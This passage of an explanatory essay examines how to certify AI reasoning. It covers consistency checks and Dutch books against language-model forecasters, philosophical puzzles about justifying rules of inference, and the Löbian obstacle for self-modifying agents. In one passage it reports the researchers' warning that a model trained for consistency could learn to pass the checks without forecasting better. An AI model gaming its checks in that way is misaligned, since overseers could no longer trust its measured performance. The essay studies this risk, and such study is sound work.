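Practical tests replace the endless market with a finite set of related questions. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) look for cases where a person can't tell what the right answers are but knows how they must be related. If a system's answers break that relationship, at least one is wrong, though the test can't identify which. The renaming test for rules about trains is a check of this kind.

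One study first tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. The engine rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and these ratings should be consistent. For example, rotating or reflecting a board without pawns should not change its rating.

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating moved by more than 0.25 | Rating moved by more than 0.5 |
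|---|---|---|---|
| rotate or reflect the board | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| play the engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| swap the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.01% | less than 0.01% |

Large failures were rare but could be serious. In one position from a master-level game, the engine estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%, then at 0% after Black played the engine's recommended move. Searching eight times as many positions reduced failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A search designed to find inconsistencies found up to nine times more large failures than random sampling did, so a low failure rate on random positions can be misleading.

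Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo for bail decisions. For 78 of 1,560 defendants, the model changed its answer from denying bail to granting it when the researchers made the criminal record worse.

The language models did much worse on forecasts. The table gives the share of strong violations, those scoring above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows results for GPT-4 when prompted to answer each question together with its opposite.

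| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, opposite question included |
|---|---|---|---|
| an event and its negation add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| rewording makes no difference | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| totals and records move in only one direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The new prompt nearly eliminated the violations it targeted but did not help with the others. The increases in the last column are only about five failures each, so they may be due to chance.

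### Does consistency predict accuracy?

A forecaster's consistency can be checked immediately, while its accuracy may take years to measure. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether consistency predicts accuracy. They applied ten consistency checks to forecasts from several models, using questions from prediction markets and others generated from news articles. They counted a violation when a bettor could make a guaranteed profit from the forecasts at least as large as the profit available if a model gave 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation.

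They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, so a positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. In each column with two figures, the first is for market questions and the second for news questions.

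| Check | Violations by o1-mini | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| the same probability for a paraphrase | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| P(A) ≤ P(B) if A entails B | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| P(A) · P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |
| all ten combined | not given | 0.62, 0.49 |

The check on conditional probabilities was the best of these predictors, possibly because it is harder to pass with uninformative answers. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes the first three checks but fails this one, because its probabilities for "A" and for "B given A" multiply to 0.25, while it gives "A and B" a probability of 0.5.

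The evidence that consistency itself predicts accuracy is weaker than the highest correlations suggest. Only a few forecasters took part, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the combined figures for consistency. A language model also wrote the related questions, and another call to a language model checked them. If a "negation" was not quite the opposite of the original question, a sensible forecaster could appear inconsistent.

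### Fifteen recent models

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, avoided that problem by using events whose relationships follow from their definitions. They divided a stock's possible return for the next day into four ranges and asked separately about all 14 events that can be built from those ranges. A program then calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked.

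In one case, a model gave two neighboring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, which add up to 0.7833, but gave their union 0.8167. At those prices, buying bets on the two parts and selling a bet on the whole gains 0.0334 in every outcome, or 0.0111 per dollar across three equal bets. The 0.0111 also measures how far the answers are from coherent, since moving each of the three probabilities by that amount would remove the contradiction.

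The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. At the upper end, at least one answer in a typical set would have to change by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent. Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but ranking the models by either measure gave a very similar order (rank correlation of 0.91). The models included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the problem has not disappeared with newer systems.

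Even GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, was sensitive to irrelevant remarks. Its incoherence rose when the user mentioned having had coffee, and some remarks increased it about tenfold. The largest increases came when the user expressed optimism or a gut feeling that the probability was about 70%. The model gave identical answers in all five attempts 95% of the time, so chance variation was not the main cause. The incoherence almost vanished when the researchers asked about all 14 events in a single prompt.

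*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) also searches for Dutch books against language models, but it records only whether one exists, because a bettor can make any guaranteed profit as large as desired by raising the stakes. Andrews and Sarkar fix the total stake, so they can compare the sizes of guaranteed profits.

### Consistent and wrong

Andrews and Sarkar point out that someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is coherent, even though their predictions are wrong. Such a person assigns every event a probability of 0 or 1, the probabilities add up correctly, and nobody can make a Dutch book against the forecasts.

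This matters if developers use consistency as a training reward. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using the size of the best Dutch book as a penalty, which needs no answer key. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes a related training objective. Someone must still know how the events are related, so the judge again supplies the logic.

A penalty of this kind doesn't determine which of two conflicting answers should change. In the first example, a model could remove the conflict by lowering "A and B" from 0.7 to 0.6 or by raising A from 0.6 to 0.7. Either change reduces the penalty to zero, but if A is false, the second spreads the error from one answer to the other.

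Paleka and colleagues tried to repair forecasts without training. Their ArbitrageForecaster asks a model related questions and replaces its answers with the consistent probabilities that would guarantee the largest profit in bets against those answers. In the first example, by their measure, both probabilities would become about 0.65. If A turned out to be false, the forecast for A would be worse than before, and the forecast for "A and B" would be better by slightly more. The repair always improves the combined score for the related questions, but it can make any single answer worse.

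In Paleka and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4o-mini, the repaired forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the repair, but did not reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate. They warn that a model trained for consistency could likewise learn to pass the checks without forecasting better. They suggest having a second system look for checks the model is likely to fail. That would expose a model that adapted to only a few checks, but the forecaster who is certain of the 150% rise would still pass every check.

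## Whether rules of inference can themselves be justified

All the checks described so far rely on some logic. Lean's kernel applies modus ponens, solvers implement classical logic, and even a consistency test requires knowing that "A and B" entails A. Anyone who doubts these rules can also doubt the results of the checks. Philosophers have long asked whether anyone can answer such a doubt without using those rules.

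The answer depends on what needs certifying. Certifying an inference means showing that its conclusion follows from its premises. Certifying a rule means showing that every inference of the rule's form is valid. Certifying that a system follows a rule means showing that its outputs come from that rule and not from a different rule that has given the same results so far.

### Carroll's regress

In Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), a tortoise accepts two premises from Euclid and challenges Achilles to force it, by logic, to accept the conclusion.

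| Line | Sentence | The Tortoise's response |
|---|---|---|
| A | Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other. | accepts it from the start |
| B | The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing. | accepts it from the start |
| C | If A and B are true, Z must be true. | accepts it when Achilles asks |
| D | If A, B and C are true, Z must be true. | accepts it when Achilles asks |
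| E | If A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true. | must grant this too before it need accept Z |
| Z | The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other. | has still not accepted it |

The Tortoise first accepts A and B but not C, so Achilles asks it to accept C. It agrees and has him write C in his notebook, then points out that someone could accept A, B and C but not D, and so still not accept Z. Accepting D leads to E in the same way. When the narrator returns months later, the Tortoise has counted 1,001 steps and expects several million more.

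The usual lesson is that a rule of inference can't be replaced by another premise. Marion and Okada trace this lesson through several philosophers in *Making Rules Explicit and Following Them*. Bertrand Russell distinguished "if P, then Q", which asserts neither P nor Q, from "P, therefore Q", which asserts both. C, D and E are all "if" sentences, and adding more of them never produces a "therefore". Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing a rule is knowing how to do something, not knowing one more fact.

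People can follow a rule before anyone has stated it. Marion and Okada point out that Socrates argued for general claims by a method that Aristotle only later wrote down as a rule. They also recall the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus's example of a dog that comes to where three roads meet, sniffs two without finding its quarry's scent, and runs down the third without sniffing.

Formal systems avoid the regress by including at least one rule of inference as well as any axioms. Lean's kernel, for example, has code that carries out modus ponens, rather than looking up a sentence that states it.

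The regress shows that accepting a statement of a rule is different from following the rule. The inference from A and B to Z is still valid. Philosophers disagree about what else a person needs in order to draw the conclusion. Simon Blackburn thinks it takes something beyond fact and reason, such as a desire or a habit. Pascal Engel objects that a habit would not explain why the premises also justify the conclusion.

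### Tonk, a connective that proves everything

A system can follow its rules perfectly and still be useless. Arthur Prior showed this in 1960 with an invented connective, "tonk", which has two rules:

- From P, infer "P tonk Q".
- From "P tonk Q", infer Q.

The first rule lets us infer "Alex is a manager tonk Alex can fly" from "Alex is a manager", and the second lets us infer "Alex can fly" from that. The same two steps lead from any premise to any conclusion. A checker with these rules on its list would correctly report that both steps conform to them, even though the inference as a whole is invalid.

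Prior was attacking the idea that rules of inference give logical words their meaning. *Proof Theory and Meaning* (Restall 2007) explains that this idea works well for "and". One rule lets us infer "P and Q" from P and Q together, and two others let us infer either half from the whole. If these rules are enough to define "and", it is not obvious why the rules above fail to define "tonk".

J. T. Stevenson answered that no truth table fits tonk. The first rule requires "P tonk Q" to be true whenever P is true, and the second requires it to be false whenever Q is false, so it would have to be both true and false when P is true and Q is false. Restall notes that this answer makes truth tables the real standard and so abandons the attempt to define logical words by rules alone.

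Nuel Belnap looked for a test that concerns only proofs. He required new rules to be conservative, which means that they must not prove anything new in the old vocabulary. In the notation of *Inferentialism Structure and Conservativeness*, a system L′ that extends L is conservative when, for any premises X and conclusion A in L's language,

X ⊢ A in L′ only if X ⊢ A in L

where "⊢" means that A can be derived from X. Tonk fails because it derives "Alex can fly" from "Alex is a manager". Neither sentence contains "tonk", and the old rules did not allow this derivation.

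Belnap also suggested that rules should pick out just one connective. His example, "plonk", has only the rule that B entails "A plonk B". The rule is conservative, but both "A or B" and "if A then B" satisfy it in classical logic, so it doesn't determine what "plonk" means.

Belnap's test assumes that the old system already proves what it should in its own vocabulary. A conservative addition leaves any fallacy in the old rules in place. Even tonk passes if those rules already prove every sentence, because it then can't add any new theorems in the old vocabulary.

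The test that tonk failed can also exclude familiar rules if the old system is strict enough. Restall describes a system in which every premise must be used in the proof. Without "and", this system cannot derive Q from the two premises P and Q, because P would go unused. With the ordinary rules for "and", it can combine the premises into "P and Q" and then extract Q, so "and" fails the test in that system.

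Some philosophers doubt that tonk is as destructive as most of their colleagues think. The derivation of "Alex can fly" joins two steps into one inference, which is allowed only if entailment is transitive. Estrada-González and Romero-Rodríguez, in *How We Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Tonk*, stress that whether an argument holds depends on such assumptions about entailment. *Talking with Tonkers* disputes the consensus that tonk refutes a view on which any rules can give a word its meaning and are then automatically valid.

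### Using a rule to justify itself

One way to justify modus ponens is to argue from the meaning of "if". Suppose that P and "if P then Q" are both true. By the truth table for "if", if both are true, then Q is true. So Q is true. Boghossian (2001) observes in *Knowledge of Logic* that the last step of this argument is itself modus ponens.

The argument is "rule-circular" because it relies on the rule it is meant to justify. Its conclusion is not one of its premises, which would be a more obvious fault, but many philosophers still think that such an argument justifies nothing.

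Boghossian considers the alternatives and finds problems with each. Some philosophers claim that we simply see that modus ponens is valid, but nobody has explained how this kind of seeing works. Others point out that we cannot conceive of a counterexample. But we discover that by reasoning, just as we work out that there can't be a married bachelor, so this justification again relies on logic.

W. V. Quine proposed to justify logic by experience. On his view, we should choose the combination of theory and logic that best predicts what we observe. But comparing the combinations also takes logic. For example, we have to reason that the best set of predictions is the one with a certain property, that a given set has that property, and that it is therefore the best.

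Boghossian concludes that if rule-circular arguments are never allowed, we have no justification for our basic rules. He adds that we then have no right to use these rules, and that whatever we deduce with them is unjustified too. That includes the conclusion that the rules are unjustified, since he reached it by deduction. He therefore thinks the ban on rule-circular arguments should be reconsidered.

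Michael Dummett defended rule-circular arguments by distinguishing persuasion from explanation. Someone who doubts induction needs persuading, and a circular argument can't persuade them. Most people already accept deduction and only need to know why it works. *To Explain Deduction* (2017) describes the deepest part of Dummett's project as explaining how deduction can be both legitimate and a source of new knowledge. Supporters of rule-circular arguments think they can justify our own belief that our rules are valid. As *Knowledge of Validity* notes, supporters don't offer these arguments to sceptics who refuse to use modus ponens.

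### Haack's objection

Haack (1976) argued in *The Justification of Deduction* that justifying deduction raises problems much like those of justifying induction. Few people are impressed by the argument that induction will usually work because it usually has, since that argument itself relies on induction. The truth-table argument for modus ponens relies on modus ponens in the same way.

Haack also constructed a matching argument for a fallacy. Affirming the consequent infers A from B and "if A then B". It would infer that Alex is a manager from the premises that Alex has access and that if Alex is a manager, Alex has access. Varzi, in *Deviant Logic, Fuzzy Logic*, a review of a later book by Haack, sets out the two arguments, which go as follows:

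| Step | For modus ponens | For affirming the consequent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppose A and "if A then B" are true. | Suppose B and "if A then B" are true. |
| 2 | By the truth table, if A and "if A then B" are true, B is true. | Then if B is true, "if A then B" is true. |
| 3 | So B is true. | By the truth table, if A is true, then if B is true, "if A then B" is true. |
| 4 | | So A is true. |

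In the right-hand column, step 3 has the form "if A is true, then X", where X is the whole of step 2. Step 4 infers from X that A is true, which is affirming the consequent. Each argument uses the rule it is meant to justify. If this circularity is acceptable for modus ponens, it seems equally acceptable for the fallacy.

We cannot reject the second argument by calling its last step invalid, because the validity of the two rules is in dispute. Haack also rejects Dummett's distinction. If we needed no persuasion about rules we already accept, any belief that everyone held would count as justified. Supporters of classical logic and of its rivals could also each offer explanations of this kind for their own rules.

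A better reply is that affirming the consequent does not fit the way we normally establish "if" sentences. "Alex is Alex" is true whatever else is true, so "if Alex can fly, then Alex is Alex" is true as well. Affirming the consequent lets us infer "Alex can fly" from these two sentences. The same argument proves any sentence, so affirming the consequent, unlike modus ponens, is as destructive as tonk.

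This reply distinguishes the two rules for anyone who denies that every statement can be proved without premises, as almost everyone does. It can't be used to choose between serious rivals such as classical and intuitionistic logic, since neither is known to prove every statement.

### Reasoning blindly but blamelessly

Another reply is that basic rules need no justification, because a chain of justifications cannot go on forever. Schechter and Enoch (2006, *Meaning and Justification*) agree that nobody can be required to have a non-circular justification for everything, but do not find this reply satisfactory. Someone who reasons by affirming the consequent could also call that rule basic, so an adequate answer has to explain which rules qualify.

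A rule's validity does not by itself justify a person in using it. In *Blind Reasoning*, by Boghossian and Williamson, Boghossian considers someone who infers from "n is greater than 2" that xⁿ + yⁿ does not equal zⁿ, where all the numbers are positive whole numbers. Fermat's Last Theorem shows that this inference never leads from truth to falsehood, but a person who knew of no proof would not be justified in making it. Nor would a reasoning model that made a valid inference by luck. A solver can certify the inference, but that certification is not evidence that the model had a good reason to make it.

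Boghossian suggests that our most basic inferences are "blind but blameless": we make them without first establishing that they are valid, and we may do so because using them is part of understanding words like "if". Williamson replies that someone can understand a logical word while rejecting the inferences supposedly needed to understand it. Vann McGee, for instance, plainly understood "if", yet he published what he took to be counterexamples to modus ponens.

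### Plus or quus

Even if someone could certify modus ponens or addition as a rule, it would still be hard to establish that a particular person or machine follows it. In 1982, Saul Kripke presented an argument about this that he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains it with an invented operation called "quus":

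x quus y = x + y if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise

Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and you now work out 68 + 57 and answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", an operation that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum you did before this one fits both operations, but if you meant quus, you should have answered 5.

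The sceptic accepts that 68 + 57 is 125 and that you remember your past sums correctly, but challenges you to find a fact about yourself that makes it true that you meant addition. If you answer that you learned a general rule, such as counting out two groups of objects together, the sceptic can reinterpret "count" as well, because you have only ever counted finitely many groups.

A popular answer is that you were disposed to give the sum, even in cases that never came up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke raised two objections. First, your dispositions are finite too, because some numbers are too long for you to add. A version of quus that differs from plus only for such numbers fits all your dispositions. Second, being disposed to give an answer doesn't make it the answer the rule requires. Someone who regularly forgets to carry is disposed to give wrong sums,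 but we would still say they mean addition and make mistakes.

Some philosophers defend more elaborate versions of the dispositional answer. Others hold that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic fact that nothing simpler explains. Kripke, on Wittgenstein's behalf, proposes giving up the search for such a fact and appealing instead to a community that corrects its members' answers.

Wright (2007), in *Rule-Following Without Reasons*, describes a dilemma about what makes an answer correct. If the correct answer is whatever the community agrees on, the whole community can never be wrong, but if it is fixed independently of anyone's judgment, it is hard to explain how people know it. In Wright's reading, Wittgenstein thought that rules would not exist without widespread agreement, but that agreement doesn't decide what a rule requires in a given case. Wittgenstein gave no account of what does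 decide it, because he thought none was needed.

If nothing in the process is random, a neural network's weights determine its output for each input, but not whether a wrong sum is a mistake in addition or a correct result under some other rule. That depends on what the system is supposed to be doing.

### Applying quus to language models

The position paper *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, October 2026) applies this argument to tests of language models. A model's training examples correspond to your past sums. Passing more tests only adds to a finite list of cases, so it cannot establish that the model has acquired the general rule. In the two-train example from the renaming test, two different rules likewise fit both trains.

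Barman and colleagues also consider the reply that a community's practice determines the rule. They note that people go on correcting a speaker, while a model under test is checked only against a fixed record of past judgments.

They recommend testing whether a model can form a general rule and apply it to new cases. In one experiment, they gave models a word problem about a woman who collects 16 eggs, eats three, uses four for baking and sells the rest for $2 each. Each model had to write the general formula, (a − b − c) · d, and then use its own formula on a problem with the same structure but different numbers and story. The team used 214 such pairs of problems.

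| Model | Solved the second problem directly | Solved it with its own formula | Solved it with its own formula and the most extreme numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 91.6% | 86.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |

The two models look equally good when they solve the problem directly, but the smaller one is much worse at using its own formula. Even correct formulas often didn't lead to the right answer. Qwen3-32B wrote 191 of them and answered correctly with 181 at first, but with only 90 when the numbers were most extreme.

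In another experiment, Barman and colleagues gave models a rule for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked them to write down every intermediate state. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% with five-digit numbers to 39% with 35-digit numbers, while Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 82% to zero. At five digits, Qwen3-32B wrote a correct series of states for only 24 of its 90 correct sums.

The falling accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems that a model lacks the rule, because longer sums give it more chances to slip. A 35-digit sum takes seven times as many steps as a five-digit one. A model that followed the rule but slipped at a constant rate would get about 0.90⁷, or 48%, of the long sums right if it got 90% of the short ones right. Qwen3-32B's 39% is not far below that. The same calculation gives 25% for Llama, so slips at a constant rate can't explain its score of zero.

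Kripke's sceptical challenge applies even to a model that never makes a mistake, so it does not predict that accuracy will fall. A model that passed every test Barman and colleagues propose would still have passed only finitely many. Their tests can rule out many wrong rules that an ordinary benchmark would miss, which is useful even if no test can rule out all of them. They tested ten open models, which were considerably weaker than the best models of late 2026.

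Anyone who can read a system's rules has other evidence. One can prove, for example, that a short addition program gives the correct sum for every pair of numbers, provided the computer runs the code correctly and has enough memory. Kripke would reply that a real machine can break down, and that what counts as a breakdown depends on what its designer intended. This is seldom a practical problem for an engineer who knows what the program is for. The main difficulty with language models is that nobody can yet read their rules from their weights in this way.

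### Teaching someone a basic rule

Carroll's story also suggests the question of whether someone who lacks a basic rule of inference can learn it by being told what it is. Kripke raised this question in lectures in the 1970s, and the philosopher Romina Padró later named it the adoption problem.

Suppose someone accepts that all managers have access but never concludes that any particular manager does. This person lacks the rule of universal instantiation. A teacher explains, "Whatever is true of everything is true of each particular thing." The person believes the teacher, but the explanation is itself a general statement, and applying it to the statement about managers requires the same rule the person lacks.

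Explaining modus ponens to someone runs into the same difficulty. The explanation would be that if P and "if P then Q" are both true, then Q is true. Someone who accepts this, along with P and "if P then Q", still needs modus ponens to conclude Q.

In *Blind Reasoning*, Boghossian finds a similar circularity in the idea that an inference is justified only if we can know that it is valid. In his example, he concludes that the pianist Martha Argerich is playing tonight because it is the 20th, and if it is the 20th, she is playing. Even if he knows that every inference of this form is valid, he can apply that knowledge only by reasoning that this inference has the right form and is therefore valid. To do that, he must already be entitled to make inferences of the kind he is trying to justify.

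The problem affects only the most basic rules. Someone who can already use universal instantiation and modus ponens can learn XOR elimination from a sentence that states it, because those two rules are enough to apply the sentence to new cases. The PROOF-R1 model's success with rules it had not been trained on is consistent with this, since the model could already apply stated rules to particular cases.

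A system can also acquire a basic rule without being told it. A programmer can write code that performs modus ponens. Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities a model assigns to possible continuations, which can establish a habit of inference without adding a premise. But someone still has to find out which rule the training produced, and the results of any finite set of tests will fit more than one rule.

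### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

Proof systems for mathematics have axioms as well as rules. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, limits what such a system can prove about itself. It applies to any theory T that meets three conditions:

- A program can list T's axioms.
- T contains enough arithmetic to represent its own proofs as numbers and to establish basic facts about them. Peano arithmetic is more than enough.
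- T is consistent.

A theory that meets these conditions cannot prove Con(T), the sentence of arithmetic that expresses T's consistency.

Gödel's result holds only under certain conditions. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that expresses its own consistency. The logician Dan Willard constructed weak theories of arithmetic that prove their own consistency. They avoid Gödel's result partly because they cannot prove that every pair of numbers has a product.

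Martin Löb proved a closely related theorem in 1955. Let □P be the sentence of arithmetic that expresses "T proves P". If T meets the first two conditions, then

if T proves □P → P, T proves P.

The sentence □P → P expresses that T is trustworthy about P. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only about sentences that it already proves. The proof uses three facts about T:

1. If T proves P, it also proves □P.
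2. T proves that □(P → Q) and □P together imply □Q.
3. T proves □P → □□P.

It also uses Gödel's method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves. For any P, this method gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "□L → P". Suppose that T proves □P → P. Then T can reason as follows:

1. L implies "□L → P", so □L implies □(□L → P), by the first two facts.
2. □L therefore implies "□□L → □P", by the second fact.
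3. □L also implies □□L, by the third fact, so □L implies □P.
4. □P implies P, by assumption, so □L implies P.

The result of step 4, "□L → P", is equivalent to L, so T proves L. By the first fact, T also proves □L, so by step 4 it proves P.

Gödel's theorem follows if P is the false sentence "0 = 1". T is consistent as long as it doesn't prove 0 = 1, so Con(T) is the sentence "not □(0 = 1)", which is equivalent to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. If T proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent.

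For the same reason, a sound theory of this kind cannot prove its own soundness. Such a proof would establish □P → P for every sentence P, including 0 = 1. The theory cannot even express its soundness in a single sentence, because, as Alfred Tarski showed, a theory like this cannot define truth for its own language.

Modus ponens can be defended by an argument that uses modus ponens, but a fallacy can be defended in the same way. For a consistent theory of arithmetic, even a circular defense is unavailable. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory that includes enough arithmetic and whose axioms can be listed by an algorithm can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

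Gödel's theorem limits what a theory can prove about its rules and axioms taken together. T can still certify individual inferences, and a proof in Peano arithmetic that 53 divides 212 is still valid. One can also still prove, within ordinary mathematics, that the rules of first-order logic are sound.

### What a stronger system can certify

A stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is consistent. For instance, standard set theory proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent by constructing the set of whole numbers and showing that Peano's axioms are true of it. But if set theory is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. Adding the assumption that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists gives a theory that can prove set theory consistent, but the consistency of this larger theory is then in question.

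The same happens if we add Con(T) to T as an axiom. The new theory, T₁, proves that T is consistent but cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Adding Con(T₁) gives T₂, and so on, much as in the Tortoise's notebook. The comparison isn't exact, because each theory proves something the one before it couldn't.

A theory can sometimes be proved consistent without using one that is stronger in every respect. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic using very elementary reasoning about numbers plus one principle that Peano arithmetic cannot prove, a form of induction over an infinite ordering. His method does not prove everything that Peano arithmetic proves. Someone who doubts Peano arithmetic might therefore accept Gentzen's proof, but only if they accept his extra principle.

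A proof in a stronger system is most useful when the doubt concerns a program rather than the theory it implements. For example, the correctness proof for Con-leche, the Lean checker, can reassure someone who worries about mistakes in the checker's code, but not someone who doubts the set theory that the proof assumes to be consistent.

### Agents that build their own successors

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) applied Löb's theorem to AI systems that modify or replace themselves. They considered an agent that acts only when it has proved in a theory T that the action serves its goals. The agent must decide whether to build a successor that works in the same way, perhaps on faster hardware.

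The agent can't foresee everything the successor will do, so it needs a general argument. The successor will take an action only if T proves the action is good. If everything T proves is true, all the successor's actions will be good. But the agent reasons in T, and by Löb's theorem T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only for sentences P that it already proves. An agent designed in this straightforward way therefore cannot approve even an exact copy of itself.

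The agent could approve a successor that uses a weaker theory whose soundness T can prove. That successor could approve only a still weaker one, so each generation could prove less than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe technical ways around the obstacle but consider them only partial solutions. They leave open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself.

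Present-day reasoning models act without first requiring a proof, so the obstacle does not apply to them directly, but it would apply to a system designed to accept only changes it had proved safe.

Probabilities allow a weaker kind of self-trust. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor, the idealized market described earlier, has this property. Roughly, if a sentence's price is assumed to be above 70 cents on some later day, its current price under that assumption is at least 70 cents. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the market never proves that its later prices are right. Like the market's other guarantees, this one holds only in the long run.
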